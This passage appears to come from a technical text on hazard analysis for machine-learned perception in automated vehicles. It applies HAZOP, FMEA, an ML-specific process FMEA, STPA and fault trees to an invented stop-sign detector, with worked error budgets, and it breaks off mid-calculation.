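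The definition of a miss and the treatment of computing time need the same scrutiny. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that a team may reasonably ignore a miss in a single image in the middle of a track if it can prove that the gap is irrelevant to the driving task. Some test methods assign each detection to the moment when the camera took the image, so they leave out the delay before the driving software receives the result. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

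Even a well-chosen limit can be too coarse if it only distinguishes between pass and fail. Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor channel first measures an obstacle accurately enough, and keep it as a continuous quantity in their simulation. A fixed threshold would count a detection one metre late as a total failure, although the car might still stop in time or hit the obstacle at a much lower speed. The same approach would suit the stop-sign car. If the component confirms a sign two metres late, the car may brake harder or stop just over the line, but if it never confirms the sign, the car enters the junction at full speed.

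## Finding failure modes and their causes in the model, the data and the training process

The developers of the stop-sign network know from the limit on lost signs how good it has to be, but they still have to find out how it can fail and why. Two established techniques can help, HAZOP (the guide-word method) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team records each kind of failure with its cause and effect and decides what to do about it. Both techniques need some changes to suit a trained model.

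### Guide words for the component's output

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the early 1970s. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) illustrates it with a valve that lets through too much flow, where the valve is the item, flow is the parameter and "too much" is the guide word. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides the procedure into four steps. Experts first form a team and agree on the scope. They then split the system into elements, combine guide words with each element's attributes, and look for the hazards, causes and remedies of every deviation that makes sense.

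The guide words, which a HARA applies to the behaviour of the whole car, apply here to the AI component's output: a sign's class, its position, a confidence value and the time of delivery. "No" output means a missed sign, and "late" output means that the component confirms the sign too near the line. "Other than" can mean a wrong class, such as a stop sign reported as a give-way sign, or a wrong position, which makes the sign seem to belong to another road.

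The HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* points out, so each team has to adapt the existing ones. Applying six guide words to four attributes gives 24 combinations, and considering 20 road conditions for each would make 480. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that the results become questionable if there are too many or too few guide words, or if the boundary of the study is vague. It is easier to review the 24 combinations without road conditions first, discard the meaningless ones, and look for triggering conditions only for the rest.

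### The failure-mode table

An FMEA works from the bottom up, starting with the ways each item can fail (its failure modes). For each failure mode, the team records the cause, the effect on the larger system and any existing controls. It then rates severity, frequency (called "occurrence") and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN) and deals with the highest numbers first. The latest general standard, SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), covers products, processes and software.

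The deviations from a HAZOP can serve as the failure modes of an FMEA. For the stop-sign component, six invented entries might look like this:

| Failure mode | Triggering condition | Effect on the car | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | The sun is low behind the sign | It enters the junction without stopping | Stop signs on a checked map as a second source |
| Late detection | A parked lorry hides the sign until the last 20 metres | It brakes hard and stops past the line | Lower speed wherever something blocks the view of the roadside |
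| Misplaced sign | Two roads meet at a narrow angle | It stops for the other road's sign or ignores its own | Comparison of the sign's position with the lanes on the map |
| Wrong class | Snow covers the lettering | It takes the sign for a give-way sign and only slows down | Treating every octagonal sign as a stop sign |
| Phantom sign | The van ahead has a stop sign printed on its back | It brakes hard with traffic behind it | Rejection of signs that move along the road |
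| Overconfident output | Dirt on the windscreen blurs the image | It gives a wrong camera result priority over a correct map | Comparison of stated confidence with measured accuracy in each condition |

The component's developers can fill in the second column, but they need the vehicle-level analysis for the third. An FMEA considers one failure at a time, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists missed interactions between failures among the method's weaknesses. In the table, for example, the map is the remedy for a missed sign, but an overconfident component makes the car disregard the map. The team can find such pairs by checking each measure for other entries that would disable it.

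Measures can also cause new failures. If the car treats every octagonal sign as a stop sign, snow on the lettering no longer matters, but an octagonal shop sign may now make the car brake. The team therefore has to go through the table again after adding a measure.

### Why the analysis stops at the model's edge

An FMEA of the camera's circuit board can cover individual resistors, but the weights of a network have no separate functions that could fail. Nobody specified what the twelfth layer of the stop-sign network should produce, so an analyst can't tell when its output is wrong. The analyst can instead examine the network's final outputs, the data and the steps people took to make the network.

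Qi and colleagues apply HAZOP at three levels to an underwater robot that looks for its dock with cameras and a trained object detector. At the system level, one hazard is an erratic path, which can occur when the camera delivers no data. One remedy is an acoustic guidance system. The middle level covers model development, from data collection and labelling to deployment. A wrong label at this level leads to low accuracy, which Qi and colleagues call a latent hazard because it cannot cause an accident directly.

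They also add guide words for this work. "Perturbed" means data that an attacker has altered. "Incapable" means data that people cannot label, such as an image in the stop-sign project so blurred that an annotator cannot tell whether it shows a sign.

The innermost level of the analysis covers the inside of the model. The elements are single layers in a network of up to five layers, and blocks of layers in a larger one. A typical failure mode is "wrong extracting" of features. Its causes include an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch that a layer processes at once) and a badly chosen learning rate. People choose these values when they design and train the network, so a team loses little by listing them under the development process. Qi and colleagues let the analysis stop before this level if measures at the higher levels already deal with every hazard.

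The cause of a weakness affects the choice of remedy. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish limitations due to a network's "nature", meaning its architecture, from those due to its "nurture", meaning poor data, labels or training. Developers can often correct the second kind with better data. But a network's vulnerability to tape on a stop sign may lie partly in its architecture, in which case more images may not remove it. When an FMEA proposes collecting more data, a reviewer should ask why the team thinks the data are the problem, because that remedy is easy to enter in every row.

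### Ratings are not probabilities

The RPN is a poor guide to risk. An article in The Robot Report gives the example of a catastrophic failure with a severity of 10 and ratings of 1 for occurrence and detection. Its RPN is 10, the same as for a failure with a severity of 1 that is hard to detect. Multiplying the three ratings also treats ranks as quantities. If a team's scale defines an occurrence of 3 as one failure in 100,000 signs and 6 as one in 500, the rating doubles while the frequency rises by a factor of 200.

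Detection is also ambiguous for a trained component. In a factory, it means that a check finds the defect before the product leaves. For the stop-sign car, it could also mean that the car notices the error while driving. A second annotator may catch a wrong label, and the map may reveal a missed sign. These are separate safeguards, so one number cannot represent both.

For a trained component, the frequency should come from tests under each condition. It is the share of signs that the car meets in that condition, multiplied by the error rate there. In the earlier budget, one sign in a hundred stood against low sun, and the component could miss one in 10,000 of these. Suppose a test with 4,000 such signs produces 12 misses, or 0.3%. That is 30 times the allowance. Low sun alone would then make the car miss

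0.01 × 0.003 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ of all signs,

which is 15 times the limit for all causes together. Now suppose that only one sign in 2,000 has heavy snow on it but the component misses 5% of these. Snow contributes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as much as the sun, although the component is about 17 times worse at snowy signs. An expert who rated the two conditions from experience could easily get their order wrong.

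Estimating such figures takes a lot of data when errors are rare, and Werling and colleagues insist on stating how uncertain each estimate is. Before any test results exist, ratings can still help a team decide what to examine first. The team should then keep severity separate from the other ratings, so that a low product of the ratings never removes a potentially fatal failure from the list.

### An FMEA of the training process

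Manufacturers have long used process FMEA, in which a team analyses each step of production instead of the product. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this to machine learning, treating training as the production line and the model as the product. The method's developers come mainly from the self-driving company Torc Robotics, with one from the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland.

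Their line has eleven steps. Engineers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess the data. They train the model, tune it and analyse it, then deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback from its use. They validate the model after deployment because they often have to adapt it to the limited memory and computing power of the car's processor. The adapted model can produce different outputs from the original, so testing the original is not enough.

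The accompanying template is a spreadsheet that anyone can download. Schmitt and colleagues filled in four columns: the step, the failure mode, its possible causes, and a best practice or control for each cause. The users add the effect, the ratings, further actions and the person responsible. Three entries for the preprocessing step read, slightly shortened:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Control |
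|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values introduces biases | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Incorrect | Insufficient preprocessing | Wrong normalisation or scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automated feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering makes the model perform worse | Records of all transformations |

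Feature engineering means choosing and computing the model's inputs. The "incorrect" entry describes a real danger for the stop-sign car. Suppose the developers train the network on images with one brightness scale, and a later update to the car's image program changes that scale. Night images then reach the network darker than any it was trained on. Engineers could find the mismatch by running the same raw images through the programs used in training and in the car and comparing the results, but automated feature engineering would not reveal it. Records of transformations, the control in the last entry, help an engineer find a mistake afterwards but do not prevent it. A team should therefore check that every control in the template acts on the cause beside it.

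Other entries fit the stop-sign project better. One is a data request that comes so late, or takes so long, that the seasons change. A team that asks for low-sun images in March may not get its images until June, when the sun is higher during the hours when most people drive. Another is validation on a test set that depends on the training set. If both contain images of the same junctions, the network may do well because it has already seen the surroundings, and its measured error rate will be lower than its error rate at new junctions. The control is an independent dataset, with images of different junctions.

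Schmitt and colleagues concede that machine-learning experts already know most of these measures. But the experts tend to apply them when a model performs badly, while the method requires them to go through the whole process beforehand. The method also gives developers and safety assessors, who often misunderstand each other, a common document.

In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the method's developers said that it does not replace a HARA and that the required rigour has to come from the vehicle level. One of them sketched how a team might use the ASIL D limit for random hardware failures to calculate how correct its images must be. This would be a mistake, because no formula converts that limit into a tolerable share of wrong labels. A team could instead start from the error rate it derived for the component, deliberately corrupt some labels, retrain the network and measure how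 much worse it performs.

The 2025 paper was conceptual, but *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and revises the process. It now begins with a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and carries out a hazard analysis of the whole system. Another new step covers constructing the ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct in training and testing, or the reward signal for a system that learns by trial and error. The original eleven steps had no separate place for labelling, which is a serious gap for components such as sign detectors. The paper also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning.

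The paper also relates the method's documents to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and other standards, which should save work for a team that has to show conformity. None of its four stated contributions compares projects with and without the method. There is therefore good evidence that teams can use the ML FMEA, but less evidence that it makes their models safer.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar analysis that also records an observable signal for each failure and includes organisational causes, such as weak control of changes or unclear rules about whom to inform. For example, if an annotator notices that the instructions do not mention road workers' hand-held signs but has nobody to ask, several annotators will label such signs differently. A table that covers only technical causes would leave out the reason for this inconsistency.

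### From a fault in the data to a hazard

A fault in a dataset can make a vehicle less safe on the road by causing the network to learn an error or a test to miss one. The most damaging faults do both, so testing does not reveal the error that the network learned.

Suppose the annotators of stop-sign images save time by skipping every sign less than 20 pixels high. In training, these small signs count as background, so the network learns to ignore distant signs. On the road it detects signs late, and on a wet surface the car cannot stop in time. If the annotators apply the same rule to the test images, missing these signs does not count as an error, and the network gets a good score. Random mistakes by annotators do less harm than a consistent rule, because they do not teach the network to ignore a particular kind of sign.

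A requirement that looks sensible can leave gaps in a dataset. One sample requirement in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* allows annotated pedestrians only if at most 70% of the body is hidden. Such a limit can improve label quality, since people find it hard to outline something they can barely see. But if the same rule applied to stop signs, neither the training data nor the test data would contain signs almost covered by branches. The safety analysis would have to deal with those signs in another way, for instance by using the map.

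An unrepresentative training set can do harm even if it covers every condition and every label is correct. Training usually reduces the average error over the whole set. If night images make up 1% of the set, a doubling of the night error rate from 2% to 4% raises the average by only 0.02 percentage points, so training puts little weight on preventing it. For a fleet that drives 40% of the time at night, the same doubling would raise the average error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

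Engineers can check automatically whether a dataset meets its written requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a dataset that must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset with 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations, which shows that 1,500 images bypassed the annotation process. This check is useful for finding faults in the process, but it would pass a dataset of 10,000 annotated images that all show summer days. Reviewers must also trace each dataset requirement up to a requirement on the AI system, because they can't judge whether 10,000 images are enough without knowing which safety requirement that number serves.

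The same links allow engineers to trace an error backwards. Developers often respond to a missed sign by collecting more images of the same kind, and the Torc developers warn that this can be the wrong remedy, because the data may be sufficient but systematically mislabelled. For the misses in low sun, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Count the training images with low sun and compare the number with a condition that the network handles well. Suppose there are 3,000 for low sun and 3,000 for rain, which causes few misses. A simple shortage is then unlikely.
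2. Have a second group label a sample again. Suppose they find that 90 of 300 low-sun signs have no label, because the first annotators worked on dark screens and could not see them.
3. Look for the reason in the labelling instructions, the tools and the dataset requirements, and check whether the test set has the same fault.
4. Correct the labels, train the network again and repeat the test. If the misses remain, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the camera.

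The team needs the last step because a plausible fault in the data may not have caused the error. Without that step, the team has shown only that wrong labels and missed signs occur together.

### Finding triggering conditions

Most of this work depends on knowing which conditions to examine. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) used guide words to compile a public checklist of conditions that make images difficult for computer vision. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on it for a year and produced more than 900 entries. In an annotated copy of the checklist, applying the guide words "part of" to a light source's position leads to a lamp or sun that is only partly in view, which can cause overexposed areas and reflections inside the lens. "Where else" leads to a light source in an unexpected position, which can reduce the detection rate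 of an algorithm trained on older scenes. For the stop-sign network, this might be the winter sun if all the training images come from summer.

A team can turn such a list into test cases and count how many of them its dataset covers. The team can also use what engineers know about similar products. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* calls this error guessing and gives the example of shadows that a camera system mistakes for obstacles. Engineers find real images of the problem, create synthetic ones, and add both to the tests.

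Other methods begin with the network's errors. An analyst can search the missed signs for shared features, such as the headlights near signs in night images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* automates part of this search with fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "dense fog" or "far away" instead of sharp limits. A program learns the rules from records of where the perception component did well or badly. For the stop-sign network, one rule might be that detection is unreliable if the sign is far away and the fog is dense. An engineer can judge whether such a rule makes sense, and the car can use it while driving to predict when perception will be unreliable. However, the rules can contain only recorded quantities, so the program cannot find a rule about low sun if the records do not include the height of the sun.

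### What lists miss

A team using HAZOP or FMEA can list only the failures it can imagine, which is the main objection to both methods. The developers of the ML FMEA accept this and call their method one of many tools for dealing with the unknown dangers that ISO 21448 covers. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is also subjective. Two experts may describe the same cause in different words or overlook it for different reasons.

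HAZOP's fifty years in the chemical industry are weaker evidence than they seem that it will work on a network, because nobody knows a network's parts the way a plant's designers know what every valve is for. The CV-HAZOP checklist provides a more direct test. Zendel and colleagues found that six algorithms did clearly worse at the listed hazards than they did on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017) reports broadly the same result for nine algorithms: images with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. The experts had therefore anticipated conditions that do make algorithms perform worse.

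These algorithms estimate depth from pairs of images, which is a different task from recognising signs. The studies also show only that the listed hazards matter, not how many are missing. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports over 1,000 entries in the checklist, so the earlier list of 900 was incomplete.

A team can get a rough idea of how much its own list lacks. Suppose two groups work separately on the stop-sign network. One finds 40 triggering conditions and the other 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second group has found 25 of the first group's 40. If it has found the same share of all conditions, there are

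50 × 40 / 25 = 80

in total, of which the two groups together know 65. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number is probably higher than 80, because engineers with similar training tend to think of the same obvious conditions.

The team can also check its list of conditions against test results. Suppose it takes 200 missed signs and tries to assign each to a condition on the list. If 30 fit none of them, the list fails to explain 15% of these errors, and those 30 images are the best place to look for new conditions. This check, too, misses conditions that are absent from the test set.

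Large language models can also suggest entries. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, used them to draft FMEAs from system diagrams. Poor diagrams made the drafts markedly less precise, and the models could not reliably devise new ways of detecting failures, so people had to validate the results. These limitations matter less for widening a list of triggering conditions than for a finished FMEA, because an engineer can test a suggestion directly, for example by photographing a stop sign reflected in a shop window and running the network on the photograph.

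## Analysing unsafe control actions with STPA

Some accidents happen even when no part of the system fails, so a list of failure modes does not include them. Engineers can look for such accidents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first identifies which commands would be dangerous in which situations, and then works out why a person or a program might give them.

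The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the idea with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software began reading the sensors early to spread the load on the processor, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved normally, and the software had met its requirements.

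In another of their examples, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked against thieves, but it also disabled the company's cars on moving ferries, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that treats safety as a control problem in which people and programs have to keep a system within safe limits. In this theory, broken parts are only one of several reasons why control can fail.

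### Losses, hazards and the boundary

In the first step, the team decides which losses the analysis should prevent. A loss can be anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, so it need not involve an injury. For the stop-sign car, the list might be:

- L1: A person dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: The car or other property suffers damage.
- L3: The car commits a traffic offence.

L3 covers a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists traffic violations and the erosion of user trust among the losses for a motorway driving function.

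The team then names the hazards and links each to its losses:

- H1: The car enters a junction with a stop sign before it has stopped (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: The car brakes hard where the traffic behind does not expect it (L1, L2).
- H3: The car stops with its front in the crossing lane (L1, L2, L3).

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten entries and leaving out causes such as "brake failure". They draw the system boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control, so the car, its software and its map are inside it, and the sun, parked vans and crossing cyclists are outside. A hazard belongs on the list if it would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, however rare.

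### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, with commands running down and feedback running up. A simple version for the stop-sign car has three levels. The planner is the part of the driving software that decides when to brake and when to drive on.

| Controller | Commands | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Software and map updates, limits on where the car may drive | The fleet | Incident reports and driving records |
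| Planner | Brake, release the brake, drive on | The car's motion | Confirmed signs, the map, speed, crossing traffic |
| Brake controller | Brake pressure | The wheels | Wheel speed |

Every controller has a process model, which is its stored picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm that uses this model to choose commands. The AI component supplies feedback to the planner but gives no commands, so it is not a controller in this table. Its errors enter the analysis later, as causes of a wrong process model.

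Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure can be enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. Here the AI component reports only confirmed signs, so the planner receives nothing from it both when there is no sign and when glare has made the image useless.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four cases: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or maintains it for the wrong length of time. For the planner's brake command, this yields:

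| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The planner does not command braking when the car approaches a stop sign that applies to its lane | H1 |
| Wrongly given | UCA-2: The planner commands hard braking when no stop sign applies to its lane and a vehicle follows closely | H2 |
| Mistimed | UCA-3: The planner commands braking after the last point at which the car can stop at the line | H1, H3 |
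| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The planner releases the brake before the car has stopped at the line | H1 |

The entries resemble the guide-word results in the HARA, but each belongs to a specific controller and command. The analyst then does the same for "drive on", where the most obvious danger is that the planner gives the command while a car is crossing.

Each entry has to describe the actual situation. "The planner does not brake because it has missed the sign" would be wrong because it names a cause, which would make the team less likely to look for others. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. The map may reveal a missed sign, but UCA-1 remains because the map can be wrong at the same time.

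The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which uses STPA to find behaviour that distresses people, marks duration as not applicable to an automated car's braking command. That would be a mistake for the stop-sign car, because its planner has to hold the braking command until the car stops.

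Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but the proof does not cover the situations in which those actions occur. An analyst who does not think of the folding stop sign on a school bus will leave it out of all four rows.

The analyst turns each unsafe control action into a requirement by stating its opposite. For example, UCA-3 becomes the requirement that the planner must command braking early enough for the car to stop at the line, even on a slippery road.

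### A scenario that starts from an AI error

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller may have failed physically, its algorithm may be inadequate, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. In the following invented scenario, a wrong process model leads to UCA-1.

The car approaches a junction at 48 km/h with the sun low behind the stop sign. The network detects the sign in only two of every ten images, and the program that processes its detections needs six to confirm a sign, so the planner receives no sign from the camera. The map does not show the sign either, because the road authority put it up last week. The planner's process model therefore gives the car priority at the junction, and the planner does not brake. The car enters the junction and hits a cyclist.

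The scenario suggests three requirements besides the obvious one, a network that misses fewer signs in low sun. The AI component has to report when glare makes part of the image unusable. The planner has to slow the car near a junction after such a report, unless it has reliable information about priority. The manufacturer needs a way to learn of new signs quickly, and a rule for what the cars do until the map is up to date.

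### A scenario in which the detector is right

The next scenario leads to UCA-4. The network detects the sign in every image, the component confirms it 70 metres from the line, and the planner begins to brake gently. At 40 metres, a delivery van ahead pulls over and hides the sign. The component correctly stops reporting the sign, because its specification covers only visible signs. The planner deletes any sign that the component has not reported for one second. Engineers added this rule so that the car would not keep braking for a red advertisement that the network had briefly mistaken for a stop sign.

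The planner deletes the real sign and releases the brake. The car passes the van at 40 km/h, and the sign reappears 10 metres before the line. Six more detections take at least half a second at ten images a second, and by then the car is less than 5 metres from the line. Even on dry asphalt the car needs about 8.5 metres to stop, so it enters the junction.

No part has failed, and a test of the network on this approach would record no error, so a lower error rate would not help. The planner has to keep a confirmed sign until the car has stopped for it, or until the camera has a clear view of the sign's location and there is no sign there. This requires the component to distinguish "hidden" from "absent". The new rule also makes the planner keep false signs for longer, so the team has to recheck UCA-2 for the danger to following traffic.

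A correct command may also not be carried out, for instance if the planner commands braking but a valve sticks. Leveson and Thomas treat such cases as a separate group of scenarios, which overlaps with the hardware analysis under ISO 26262.

Newcomers can get stuck at this fourth step because the possible explanations vary so much. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the fixed form of an unsafe control action. One aim is to let reviewers look for gaps, which is hard in a collection of free-form stories.

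### The ISO example and a hands-off driving feature

Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800 contains ISO's own example of STPA. It is about five pages long and informative, so it adds no requirements. In the August 2024 draft, more than half of the annex covers causal scenarios and safety measures. The free preview does not show which function the example analyses.

The February 2026 version of *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends STPA for AI components but does not apply it. It analyses its hands-off motorway function with a HARA, a separate assessment under ISO 21448, and a cause tree that traces the possible collision to a learning problem in the network.

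An STPA of the same function would start with an unsafe control action such as "The system offers hands-off driving while the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway". It would also include the driver as a controller. The paper's HARA assigns no ASIL because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. But according to its discussion, drivers may not know which conditions apply. A driver could reasonably take the offer as evidence that the conditions are met, in which case the driver and the system would each rely on the other to check them. A control structure would reveal this circular reliance because the analyst has to write down what feedback the driver uses.

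### When one network does the driving

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into driving commands without the usual split into separately developed programs. Kou and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A monolithic network is a single model that converts sensor input into steering and braking commands. A modular network has separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, but engineers train them together.

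A monolithic version of the stop-sign car would have no "stop sign" output. Analysts could not list that output's failure modes or count missed signs, so an FMEA or HAZOP of the perception component would have nothing to examine. The car would still have a brake command, so all four unsafe control actions in the table would remain valid with "network" in place of "planner", and a test team could measure how often the car fails to brake in time.

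The fourth step is affected more, because if the network does not brake, the analyst may be unable to tell whether it failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and gave it too little weight. The scenarios with the low sun and the delivery van would look the same from outside the network, although they need different remedies.

*UniSTPA* deals only with the modular kind. Kou and colleagues object that conventional STPA treats the whole model as one controller and concentrates on the time after release. They extend the analysis to the parts inside the model and to five stages: information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. For a Level 3 motorway function they list 14 representative unsafe control actions, nine of them in the first three stages. Examples include using training scenes that lack the sharp contrast at tunnel entrances and setting a training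 objective that favours efficient cruising over safe merging.

The next step is to look for causes. Poor detection of small obstacles, for example, could come from too few examples, bad labels or a network architecture that extracts small features poorly. The resulting requirements include a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard. In operation, separate monitors check the car's motion, the quality of perception and the planned path. The perception monitor needs access to an intermediate output, so it would not work in the same form on a monolithic network.

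Including the stages before release is useful, but several entries are only loosely control actions. For example, "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" describes a poor result of training rather than a command. Much of the analysis resembles an FMEA of the training process. Kou and colleagues also say that conventional STPA would have missed most of their entries, but they do not report a conventional analysis of the same function for comparison. Leveson and Thomas already count development processes among the controls an analyst can examine.

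*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control something by trial and error. It, too, concludes that engineers must reinterpret STPA's steps, because the steps map clearly to designed components but not to a trained control policy.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in all evaluations STPA found every causal scenario that fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods had found, and many more, at much lower cost. This is a strong claim from the method's developers, and the handbook does not give the designs or counts behind it. Kou and colleagues instead rate fault trees and FMEA as cheap and STPA as expensive, but give no measurements to support these ratings.

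*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) compares STPA with the official risk assessments of two military systems. For the Black Hawk helicopter, the official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. STPA identified realistic scenarios that led to this loss, and dangerous situations in which nothing had failed. The other system, a naval vessel, entered service without regard to the STPA results and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like a scenario the analysis had identified.

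In these cases, experienced analysts using STPA found important scenarios that an official assessment had missed. The cases do not show how much STPA contributed, since a second team might have found some of the same scenarios using HAZOP.

A controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart in the winter of 2014/15 kept such differences smaller. Twenty-one bachelor's and master's students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door control, an anti-lock braking system and a collision-avoidance system. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how applicable or understandable the methods were. This offers some reassurance to a team worried about learning STPA, but none of the three systems was a trained network, and students may have different difficulties from working engineers.

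### The dispute over probabilities

STPA does not estimate how often its scenarios will happen. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and do not want analysts to argue about which circumstances are more likely. The results therefore treat the low-sun and delivery-van scenarios equally, even if one is a thousand times as frequent as the other.

Leveson does not consider STPA's omission of likelihood a defect, because nobody can estimate it accurately for a new system. Historical data come from older designs, and the way a system is used changes over time. People also judge an event improbable when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen. Official assessments tend to leave out flawed requirements and human behaviour, which makes accidents look rarer than they are. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent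 once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Leveson proposes keeping the usual table of severity and likelihood but defining likelihood as the strength of the potential controls against a hazard. In the stop-sign car, confining the car to junctions on a checked map would be a stronger control than a warning about glare. This definition can help a team early on, when it has no data and must decide where to focus. It can't show that the car meets an acceptance criterion, because a strong control does not correspond to any particular number of missed signs.

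The objection to guesses is sound, but a team can measure an error rate by driving past thousands of stop signs and counting the failures. The objection still holds in part, because the measured rate applies only to the conditions of the test.

Other researchers pass the results of STPA to a quantitative model. Kou and colleagues cite two methods that combine STPA with Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another. One assesses security risks in connected cars, and the other assesses human error when a driver takes over from a Level 3 system. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with a HARA, attaches risk measures to the results, and generates test scenarios from the unsafe control actions.

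*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* proposes giving every AI requirement a measurable quantity, estimating the remaining risk from tests and tightening the requirements until the risk meets the target. In its example, the target is at most one undesired event in a million kilometres, while the component is allowed to misjudge once in ten hours whether the car is on a permitted road. At 100 km/h, that is once in 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, at most one misjudgement in a thousand can lead to an undesired event, but the paper does not derive that factor.

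For the stop-sign car, even a rough calculation can change the team's priorities. Suppose a vehicle hides an already confirmed sign for more than a second on one approach in 2,000, and the car then fails to stop in a tenth of these cases. The delivery-van scenario alone would make the car run

1/2,000 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of all stop signs,

which is 25 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for all causes together. A team that had looked only at the network's error rate would have left this contribution out. The one in 2,000 needs evidence from the streets where the car will drive, since a fleet in a district full of delivery vans could meet the situation far more often.

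## Fault trees and Bayesian networks with AI errors in them

The stop-sign car may run a sign because the network misses it, because the planner deletes it when it is hidden behind a van, or because a part breaks. The total probability from all these causes has to stay within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, so the analyst needs a way to combine their probabilities. Engineers have long used fault trees for this when parts break. A fault tree can also include AI errors, but the usual arithmetic can then be wrong by a large factor.

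### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and branches down into its causes. A gate at each branching point shows whether any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above it (an OR gate) or all of them have to happen together (an AND gate). The branches end in basic events. The analyst assigns probabilities to these and does not break them down further.

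If two basic events A and B are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

When both probabilities are small, the last product is negligible, so analysts usually add the two probabilities at an OR gate. They also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. If a cut set contains only one event, nothing else in the car protects against that event.

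If A and B are not independent, adding their probabilities at an OR gate still never gives too low a result, because any overlap reduces the true probability. Multiplying them at an AND gate can give a result that is far too low. If B always happens when A does, the probability of both is P(A), however rare B is on its own. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the AND gates first.

### An AI error as a basic event

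Pai explains that the recommended practice in aviation is to assign probabilities only to hardware failures and leave errors in conventional software out of the fault tree. Pai departs from this for the no-entry sign detector and includes its insufficient performance as a basic event. Pai also corrects an earlier fault tree for the same system, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, even though the detector can miss a sign while every part of the system is running. The stop-sign tree also needs to distinguish missed signs from loss of function, because a self-test can reveal a dead camera but not a missed sign.

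The units also differ. The AI component has a probability of missing each sign, whereas a broken part has a failure rate per hour, and adding the two is meaningless. To convert the hourly rate, the analyst needs to know how long the failure lasts before the car or a person notices it. Suppose, as an illustration, that an electronic fault freezes the camera image once in a million hours and the car notices after six minutes on average. The image is then frozen for

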